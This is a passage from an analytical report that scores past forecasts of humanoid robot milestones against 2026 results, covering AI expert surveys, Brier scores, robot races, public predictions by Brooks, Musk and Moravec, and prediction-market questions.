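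Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so only 28 people forecast the race, 30 the laundry and 35 the LEGO. If the two framings split the 28 evenly, the medians of 5, 10 and 20 years for the race come from about 14 people. A 95 percent confidence interval for the median of 14 answers runs roughly from the fourth-lowest to the fourth-highest, a range that includes more than half of the answers. A different 14 researchers could easily have given a median several years earlier or later.

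### How the forecasts moved

The later surveys had much larger samples. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports about 250 estimates per task.

In *Thousands of AI Authors*, Grace and colleagues compare the later pooled forecasts with those from 2016 for 18 tasks, including the three robot ones. The forecast dates moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. Laundry must be among the 15, because the 2016 forecast for it was early 2022, which had already passed when the 2022 survey began. In 2023, the pooled forecasts gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50 percent chance of being feasible within ten years. These included all three robot tasks. Laundry was expected first, then LEGO, then the race, as in 2016.

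Researchers predicted an earlier date for the race milestone in 2023 than in 2022. The next table compares the answers of people who received the fixed-probabilities framing. The averages leave out the most extreme answers. A positive number means researchers expected the task sooner in 2023 than in 2022.

| Task | Change in years to 50% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km race | 3.5 years sooner | 0.3 to 6.8 |
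| Laundry | 0.7 years sooner | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| LEGO | 0.4 years later | −2.6 to 1.7 |

Only the forecast for the race changed by a statistically significant amount, and barely (p = 0.036). The team ran 39 such tests, so about two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance if nobody's opinion had changed. Thirteen did, which means that opinion about AI in general shifted, but the change for the race alone could still be due to chance.

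The 2023 survey also added the harder physical task of installing the electrical wiring in a new home from a one-sentence description "without more input from humans". That wording rules out remote control, which the older robot items don't mention. Wiring was one of the six tasks that researchers thought would probably take more than ten years.

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In her 2025 *FAQ*, she described its results as "coming soon". They should show whether researchers had already brought forward their forecasts for the race before the first Beijing half-marathon took place.

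### Levermore's scoring in 2023

Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was the first to check the 2016 forecasts systematically. Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, while the forecasts implied about nine by then. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 and concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. He also judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics.

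He had to make two choices to score the forecasts. A lab may need up to a year to carry out a feasible task, so he compared what had happened after 6.5 years with the forecasts for 5.5 years. He also rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability for which the researchers had given a date. They had given the race a 10 percent chance within five years and a 50 percent chance within ten, so he treated their forecast for 5.5 years as 10 percent. The gamma curve above gives 18 percent.

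Levermore marked all three robot items as false. For the race this was clearly right, because the best 5-kilometre time by a two-legged robot was still Cassie's 53:03, which a brisk walker can match. By his method, the robot items contributed as follows:

- Race: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01
- Laundry: (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25
- LEGO: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

These numbers give little support to his view that robotics was slow. The researchers had not expected the race or LEGO to be feasible by then, so only laundry was a disappointment, and they had given it a 50 percent chance. If the three forecasts were right and the outcomes were independent, the chance that none of the tasks would be done was 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 41 percent.

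Most of the overall penalty came from milestones that were reached earlier than forecast. Recalculating the score from Levermore's table gives a total penalty of 6.80 across the 32 milestones, an average of 0.2125. Six milestones that were reached despite a forecast probability of 10 percent, such as writing simple Python code and transcribing speech, account for 4.86 of the total. The robot milestones account for 0.27.

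A score of 0.21 is also less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would happen could have scored 0.215 by giving each a 31 percent chance. To test whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, which worsened the score to 0.31. But he shuffled only once and got an unusually bad result. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the researchers beat random assignment by about half as much as in his test.

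A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* suspected that the good score for 2016 was luck, noting that the 2022 respondents still put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months. This criticism is fair for the forecasts about language, but it has little bearing on those about robots, since no robot milestone was close to being met in 2022.

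### Whether the Beijing race settles the 5-kilometre item

Honor's robot Lightning covered 21.0975 kilometres in 50:26, or 3,026 seconds, while navigating autonomously. At the same average pace, 5 kilometres would take

3,026 × 5 / 21.0975 ≈ 717 seconds, or 11:57

Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia set a 5-kilometre road record of 12:49 in 2021. Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 track record for 5,000 metres is faster, at 12:35.36, but still 38 seconds slower than the robot's estimated 11:57. That estimate is probably conservative, because motors have less time to heat up in a short race. At the August Games the best robot ran 1,500 metres at 10.6 metres per second, about 50 percent faster than Lightning's half-marathon pace.

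A shorter race also removes some of the doubts about the half-marathon. In De's model the robot uses about 400 watts, so 12 minutes of running would use about 80 watt-hours. The robot would not need a battery change, and its team would have little reason to bring in a backup.

The closed course is a more serious objection. Barriers kept people out of the robots' way, and the organisers had offered teams maps and a rehearsal. A strict reader could argue that the words "through city streets" were meant to test navigation, since a running track would have been the obvious place to test speed alone. If the respondents in 2016 imagined a robot that finds its own way through a city, Lightning has not done what they forecast.

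But cities also close their streets for human road races, and elite runners can study the course beforehand. The item doesn't require the robot to be new to the route, or anyone to hold the race, because the test is what a leading lab could do within a year. A lab with a robot like Lightning could map 5 kilometres of closed street in almost any city, and the robot could run it faster than any human. On the most natural reading, then, the April race shows that the milestone has been met.

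Remote-controlled robots should not count, although the item does not exclude them. The survey introduced the items as "AI tasks", and if a person steers the robot, the AI only has to keep it running and upright. Excluding them does not change the result for the race, because Honor's autonomous robot was already fast enough. Its remote-controlled robot ran at a pace of 11:27 for 5 kilometres. The exclusion would matter much more for laundry and LEGO, where a human operator can supply most of the skill.

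The task probably became feasible before April 2026. Honor says it moved from phones to robots in one year, which suggests that a well-resourced lab could have started around April 2025 and succeeded in roughly the time the definition allows. If Alan Fern is right that the improvement came from engineering and investment, a lab with enough money might have done it earlier. The pooled forecast of spring 2028 was therefore about three years too late, and the median answer of ten years was about one year too late.

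### Laundry and LEGO in December 2026

No public demonstration meets the wording of either of the other two tasks. Robots can fold many kinds of garment, but in published tests they take several times longer than a shop worker, and the folding item requires equal speed. Robots have built LEGO models only with purpose-made tools and bricks in known positions, while the LEGO item requires general-purpose hardware and any set.

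Machines in industrial laundries that fold sheets and towels faster than people do shouldn't count as achieving the laundry task. They already existed in 2016, so counting them would mean the task was feasible before the survey began, and the respondents clearly didn't think it was.

A better argument for leniency is that the definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the task. Scores on handling tests rose quickly in 2026, and nobody outside the labs can rule out that a leading lab working only on folding shirts could match a shop worker within a year. The allowance also keeps both answers open until the middle of 2027. If a lab starts work in June 2026 and succeeds the following May, the task was feasible at the ten-year mark even though nobody had done it by then.

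### The score after ten years

Ten years is a convenient point for scoring because both framings give a probability for it without rounding. None of the three tasks passes the strict reading in the table, which requires a public demonstration that matches every word of the item, including a race against the fastest humans on streets that nobody has mapped for the robot. The lenient reading counts the Beijing race and assumes that a leading lab could do the other two tasks within a year.

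| Task | Framing | Forecast | Strict: not met | Lenient: met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km race | Fixed probabilities | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 km race | Fixed years | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Laundry | Fixed probabilities | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Laundry | Fixed years | 55% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| LEGO | Fixed probabilities | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LEGO | Fixed years | 57.5% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| **Average** | Fixed probabilities | | 0.44 | 0.17 |
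| **Average** | Fixed years | | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The most defensible reading lies between these two and counts the race as met and the other tasks as not met. Under this reading, the fixed-probabilities group scores 0.44 and the fixed-years group scores 0.37. Both are worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

The two groups did badly for different reasons. Most of the fixed-probabilities group's penalty came from laundry, where it was 90 percent confident and apparently wrong. Its penalty for the race is 0.25 whether or not the Beijing course counts, because it forecast 50 percent. The fixed-years group's score depends heavily on whether the course counts. It forecast 30 percent for the race, so its penalty is 0.09 if the race doesn't count and 0.49 if it does.

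Levermore's own method would give another result. With his one-year allowance, a date of December 2026, ten and a half years after the survey, would be scored against the forecasts for nine and a half years. The researchers gave the race 50 percent only for year ten, so rounding down reduces their forecast to 10 percent, and the race would contribute 0.81. The gamma curve gives 47 percent for the same date and a contribution of 0.28. Levermore warns that rounding down penalises the researchers unfairly, and here it nearly triples the penalty.

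### Why three items cannot establish forecasting skill

Even a perfect record on three items would prove little, because someone tossing a coin for each would get all three right one time in eight.

A rough calculation shows how many items a fair test would need. Take a moderately skilled forecaster who gives every event a probability of either 30 or 70 percent, and suppose that the likelier outcome happens 70 percent of the time. Each item then costs 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.49 with probability 0.3. The average is 0.21, with a standard deviation of about 0.183. To show that this forecaster is better than someone who always says 50 percent and scores 0.25, the gap of 0.04 should be at least two standard errors:

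n = (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

So it would take about 84 independent items, but the 2016 survey had only 32. Levermore's score of 0.21 for the full set has a standard error of about 0.05, so even that score isn't clearly better than always answering 50 percent.

The three robot items are also not independent. Better motors, cheaper hardware and more investment in humanoids help with all of them, so a boom in robotics could make several forecasts look too cautious at once, and a slump could make several look too optimistic. The items therefore provide less information than three unrelated questions would.

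The order of the forecasts may be more useful than the scores. In 2016 a few dozen researchers expected laundry first and the race last. About 250 people per task gave the same order in 2023, only two and a half years before Lightning's run, so a small sample can't explain it. A random ordering would put the race, which actually came first, in last place one time in three, so the error is weak evidence of poor judgment. Still, Yanran Ding says people make this mistake about laundry, and hundreds of published AI researchers seem to have made it too.

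## Dated predictions, forecasting questions and trend lines

The AI researchers in those surveys expected running to come last, but at least one robot maker predicted the sprint record ten months ahead. By contrast, forecasts of when robots would do useful work have mostly been too optimistic, and several dates have passed without the promised robots.

### Forecasts about running

In October 2025, the fastest humanoid took about 22 seconds to run 100 metres. That month, Wang Chuang, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, said that at the next World Humanoid Robot Games "we will see robots run faster than Bolt" (Peng, 2025, *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says*). A robot ran faster than Bolt on the opening day of those Games, 22 August 2026.

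This forecast is easy to judge because it specifies a human baseline and an event with a known date. It doesn't specify whether a remote-controlled robot would count, but the 2026 sprinters ran autonomously, so the forecast came true either way. Wang's reasoning was also sound. He argued that robots can improve rapidly when their makers optimise them for one task, and the makers of both Tiangong Ultra and Lightning rebuilt their robots for speed.

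A similar forecast by Wang Xingxing, the chief executive of Unitree, is harder to score because reports of it differ. Charles (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Can Now Run Faster Than Usain Bolt*, writes that Wang thought humanoids could possibly run 100 metres in under 10 seconds "as early as mid-2026", while Index.vn has "by mid-2026". According to Majumdar (2026), in *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record*, the first public runs under 10 seconds came on 22 August, and Chinese media reported a practice run of 9.32 seconds the same day. Charles's version can hardly be wrong, because it gives only an earliest date. Index.vn's version sets a deadline, which the robots missed by more than seven weeks if "mid-2026" ended on 30 June.

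Wang Xingxing had good evidence that the barrier would fall soon. In February a humanoid named Bolt had reached a peak of 10 metres per second (m/s), according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026), and Unitree later reported 10.1 m/s. A peak speed is not an average, though, because a sprinter starts from rest. If speed rises towards a maximum *v* with a time constant *τ*, the time over a distance *d* is roughly

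t = d/v + τ

For a human sprinter, *τ* is about 1.3 seconds. A robot that accelerated equally well and had a top speed of 10.1 m/s would take 9.9 + 1.3 = 11.2 seconds. Breaking 10 seconds requires a top speed of about 11.5 m/s, and matching the August record of 8.64 seconds requires about 13.6 m/s. Wang therefore predicted a 14 percent gain in top speed, and the robots gained about 35 percent.

Other forecasts were too cautious. After the first Beijing half-marathon in April 2025, Smithsonian magazine wrote that robots "won't be outrunning us any time soon". The statement has no deadline, but a robot beat the human record at the same distance exactly one year later. Charles reports that Behnam Dadashzadeh of Bournemouth University expected robots to break all human running records, but not by much. The 45 percent lead over 1,500 metres is larger than he forecast, though the 11 percent lead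 in the sprint arguably fits.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has the longest public record of dated predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and he promised to score them every year until 2050. For most of them, he gives a year before which something will not happen, marked "NET" for "no earlier than". His latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), was published in mid-2026.

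He predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He reports that no laboratory has demonstrated such a robot yet. He has also declared two of his 2028 predictions correct 18 months early, one about robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and the other about robots that carry a package from a van to inside the front door.

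These judgments look right, but a "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right because it fails only if the event comes early, and it holds even if the event never happens. Brooks's robot predictions are therefore good evidence that he was right to doubt the optimists of 2018, but they do little to show that he can predict when a robot will arrive. He says he has been a little too optimistic overall. The hands prediction will be a better test because it also has a latest date.

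Brooks judges his own predictions and has added a category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where people redefined the goal. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which get help from remote staff. The category is reasonable, since a robot that meets a weaker goal hasn't met the original one, but it lets him claim success when most people would say he was wrong. To his credit, he used a looser definition that counted against him when he scored his prediction about taxi services in 50 cities.

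Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeats a newer prediction he made in March 2025: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." People could disagree in 2036 about whether dexterity is still "pathetic", especially as he adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic. He also mentions abilities that would make a clearer test, such as grasping objects out of sight and handling several small objects at once in one hand.

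The scorecard also mentions the chief executive of a humanoid robot company, who expects the robots to be in 10 percent of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots. Companies shipped about 17,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. To reach 13 million, shipments would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year through 2030, and every robot would have to go to an American home. For comparison, launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38 percent a year for eight years, which Brooks calls very high for any complex technology.

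### Optimus and Moravec's timetable

Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, are precise enough to score. In June 2024 he expected one or two thousand to be working in Tesla's factories in 2025, according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026). In January 2025 he said the internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 that year and that he was confident several thousand would be doing useful things by December. Tesla later cut an internal goal from 5,000 to 2,000 and then lowered it again, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. In January 2026 Musk said Tesla's factories were not using Optimus "in a material way".

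Musk had also hoped for "high production" in 2026, but in January he warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow", Fortune (2026) reports. Tesla planned to unveil the third version of Optimus by the end of March, but in December it was eight months late and had no release date, according to CFi.CN's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026).

Musk's current target for Optimus is the end of 2027. Tesla expects to begin delivering robots to other companies around then, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) reports that in December Musk again gave the fourth quarter of 2027 for a useful robot built at scale, but did not say how many robots that meant. This makes the forecast harder to score than his earlier ones. In January 2025, he expected thousands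 of robots to be doing useful work in 11 months, so his target has slipped by about two years.

Hans Moravec's timetable from the 1990s was also too optimistic. In a 1999 magazine article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2010 person-sized robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard would do simple chores like dusting and taking out the garbage. He expected robots comparable to a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. He derived these dates from the growth of computing power, and he thought a lizard-like robot would need about 5,000 million instructions per second. His trend line for computers was good, and desktop processors passed that figure well before 2010, but general-purpose household robots did not follow because computing power was not the only obstacle. Robot vacuum cleaners reached homes, but each could do only one kind of chore.

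| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline or earliest date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots do simple chores | By 2010 | Missed, too early |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Dexterous hands "generally available" | Not before 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Laboratory robot gets around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Correct |
| Brooks, January 2018 | Affordable robot that gets around almost any US home | Not before 2035 | Open |
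| Musk, June 2024 | "a thousand to a couple thousand robots" in Tesla's factories | 2025 | Missed, too early |
| Musk, January 2025 | "several thousand" robots doing useful things | End of 2025 | Missed, too early |
| Brooks, March 2025 | Robot dexterity still "pathetic" | Beyond 2036 | Open |
| Smithsonian magazine, April 2025 | Robots won't outrun people "any time soon" | None | Missed, too late |
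| Wang Chuang, October 2025 | Robots "run faster than Bolt" | August 2026 | Correct |
| Wang Xingxing, 2026 | 100 metres in under 10 seconds | Mid-2026 | About seven weeks late, or correct |
| Musk, December 2026 | Useful Optimus at scale | End of 2027 | Open |

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Few of the forecasters in that table gave probabilities, but forecasting platforms provide them. On Manifold, users trade with play money, and the price of a question serves as the crowd's probability. On 19 April 2026, the day of the second robot half-marathon, traders on Manifold's *Will humans run a two hour marathon before humanoid robots?* gave people a 32 percent chance of breaking two hours first. By the end of the month, Sabastian Sawe had run 1:59:30 in London, which Powrie notes was the first official marathon under two hours, so people had won under the question's rules.

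The traders' forecast earns a poor Brier score of (0.32 − 1)² = 0.46, but it was defensible. A year earlier, when the best robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes to run a half marathon, one user already thought the contest was close to a toss-up because they expected robots to improve faster. Another pointed out that people had set about ten marathon records in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of a record in any particular week is below 1 percent. At the speed Lightning had just run, a full marathon would take 1:40:52, but somebody would have to organise a robot marathon, while people already run marathons every week.

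The same problem affects a question by Baldo (2025), *Humanoid robot breaks human marathon record before 2027?*. The robot has to cover 42.195 kilometres in under 2:00:35, and a reputable organisation has to recognise the result. After a user asked about human help, Baldo allowed remote control, battery changes and help after a fall to "make it easy for the robots", so the question no longer requires an independent robot. The April winner could have run 16 percent slower on average and still met the required time, if it could have kept going for twice the distance. Nobody appears to have held a suitable race, so a "no" at the end of December will be weak evidence of what robots can do.

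Manifold's probability for this question fell from 53 percent in May 2025 to 25 percent in September. Users traded only 186 units of play money in between, out of a total of 815, and the number of traders rose from 27 to 28. A probability that so few people can move by 28 points isn't good evidence of informed opinion. In Manifold's *Milestone events in humanoid robot development before 2030*, the probability that a humanoid would complete a marathon before 2030 was 72 percent, but only three people had traded.

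A commenter also warned people not to trade on Baldo's question, accusing him of resolving earlier ones wrongly by relying on an AI's answer. Distrust like this can move the price away from the event's probability. If an event has a 25 percent chance of happening and the judge has a 10 percent chance of resolving the question wrongly, a fair price is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30 percent.

The wording creates two more risks. The question requires a time faster than the "current" human record but also fixes the target at 2:00:35, which has not been the record since Sawe's run. A robot that finished in exactly two hours would beat the fixed target but not the current record. The requirement for a reputable organisation could also cause a dispute. No independent body ratified the 9.39-second sprint in August, and the federation that sanctions the Games grew out of the Games themselves, according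 to Carveth in *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19*.

Traders have bet more money on questions about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In May 2026, traders on Polymarket gave Tesla a 2 percent chance of selling a humanoid to the public by the end of June and 16 percent by the end of December. The rules in Polymarket's *Will Tesla release Optimus by...?* exclude factory use and pilots with business partners, so Tesla cannot satisfy them with a demonstration. On Metaculus, where people forecast without betting, the crowd in *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) gave Tesla an 8 percent chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027. Both crowds trusted Musk's dates very little, and so far they have been right.

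A similar market pays out if Optimus "(or another humanoid robot)" is on sale to the general public before 31 December 2026, according to Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?*. The careless phrase in parentheses can change the question, because Unitree already sells humanoids and a literal reader could say the condition was met from the start. The price was 20 percent in February and 17 percent in June, so traders evidently ignored the phrase and assumed the question was about Tesla.

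### What a trend line predicts

The winning robot's half-marathon time fell from 9,642 seconds in 2025 to 3,026 in 2026, a factor of 3.19. The same improvement by April 2027 would give a time of about 15 minutes 50 seconds, an average of 22 m/s. If the time kept falling by that factor each year, the winner would average 71 m/s in 2028 and about twice the speed of sound in 2030.

Two points do not determine a trend, because many different curves pass through both. If speed rises by the same number of metres per second each year instead, the forecast for 2027 is 29:55. If the time falls by the same number of seconds each year, the forecast is minus one hour, which is impossible. The data do not show which rule is best or how large the error is likely to be.

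The first two years of a new event are also unusual. Part of the 2026 gain came from stronger entrants, including a newcomer with a body built for racing, and that gain can happen only once. The Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless cars run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had a similar jump. In 2004 the best car covered less than eight of about 140 miles, and the next year five cars finished.

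Physics rules out the 15:50 forecast for any robot like the current ones. The power needed to push through the air grows with the cube of speed. For a robot with a drag area of 0.5 square metres, about that of a person, it is

P = ½ × 1.2 × 0.5 × 22.2³ ≈ 3,300 watts

or eight times the total power that De's model gives for running at 7 m/s. The feet would have a harder problem. A leg 1.05 metres long can push against the ground for about 1.1 metres of travel, which takes a twentieth of a second at 22 m/s. At five steps a second, the feet would be on the ground for a quarter of the time, so each push would have to average four times the robot's weight.

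Grip sets an even firmer limit on 100-metre times. Rubber soles can push a robot forward with a force roughly equal to its weight, which limits its acceleration to about 9.8 m/s². Accelerating at that rate all the way, it would need √(200/9.8), or about 4.5 seconds. Repeating the improvement between the 2025 and 2026 Games would give a time under 3.5 seconds in 2027, which is below that limit.

Extrapolation can also greatly underestimate progress. Between Cassie's record in 2022 and the first Games in 2025, the best 100-metre time fell by less than 5 percent a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted a time of more than 20 seconds for August 2026. The trend came from a few laboratories with general-purpose robots, and it no longer applied once companies began to build robots for sprinting.

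A better model would start with the speed that motors and cooling allow, and use results from the same robot in different years. It would use every finisher's time instead of only the winner's, and assume that improvement slows near a physical limit. Short races provide early evidence. In August 2026 the 1,500-metre winner averaged 10.6 m/s. If a robot could hold 75 to 95 percent of that speed over a half-marathon, it would average about 8 to 10 m/s and finish in 35 to 44 minutes. The main uncertainty is heat. The forecast should also include a separate probability that the organisers will change the course or the rules.

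### Why the forecasts missed

Money and attention best explain why people underestimated the runners. The 2026 Games had 666 teams, 138 percent more than in 2025, and four times as many robots, according to the Beijing government. But the larger field mattered less than some companies' heavy spending on robots built for racing, which Wang Chuang had expected. If robots' speeds had followed the same bell curve in both years, raising the field from 500 to 2,000 robots would have improved the expected best result by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

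Tesla has plenty of money, so funding alone does not explain its delays. Sellers' incentives are a more plausible part of the explanation. In January 2025, on a call about disappointing quarterly results, Musk told investors that Optimus could bring in "north of $10 trillion in revenue" (Fortune, 2025). A chief executive who wants investors to value a company for its future robots has a reason to promise early delivery.

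But incentives don't lead every seller to the same mistake. Wang Chuang sells humanoids, and his prediction was right. Brooks cites a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025 in which several heads of humanoid companies called their own field overhyped. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. Moravec had no robot to sell, and he was still too optimistic by well over a decade.

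Vague wording, such as Wang Xingxing's "mid-2026" and Brooks's "pathetic", makes forecasts harder to score, but it did not cause the largest errors. Musk's forecasts for 2025 had clear numbers and dates and were still wrong by thousands of robots.

The gap between speed and reliability fits the forecasting record best. The running forecasts that were correct or too cautious were about a single fast run, while the worst overestimates were about robots that work day after day. A team can fail many times and still set a sprint record with one success. A robot with a 1 percent chance of failing in any hour would easily get through a sprint, but would have only a 13 percent chance of working for 200 hours without a failure. Between 2025 and 2026, the winner's speed in the half-marathon more than tripled, while the share of teams that finished rose only from 30 to 46 percent. Musk lists the hands,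 the AI and durability as the unsolved problems, with durability including making sure that a robot does not wear out after a month.

Reliability may be improving faster on simple, repetitive work. Polymarket's *Humanoid prediksi & peluang* shows that in May 2026 traders gave a 50 percent chance that Figure's robots would operate for at least 200 hours without failure. Forecasters learn more from such a question than from another one about sprint times, provided that the rules define a failure.

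The record is small and biased toward striking forecasts, because people forget dull ones. It also can't fully separate the effect of money from the difficulty of reliable work, since companies have put money and effort into running. The Games' other contests, such as bricklaying, book sorting and picking up beans with tweezers, could help. Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, finds these events more interesting than the races. If teams spend as heavily on bricklaying as they did on sprinting and the robots still improve slowly, the difficulty of the work would be the better explanation for the slow progress.
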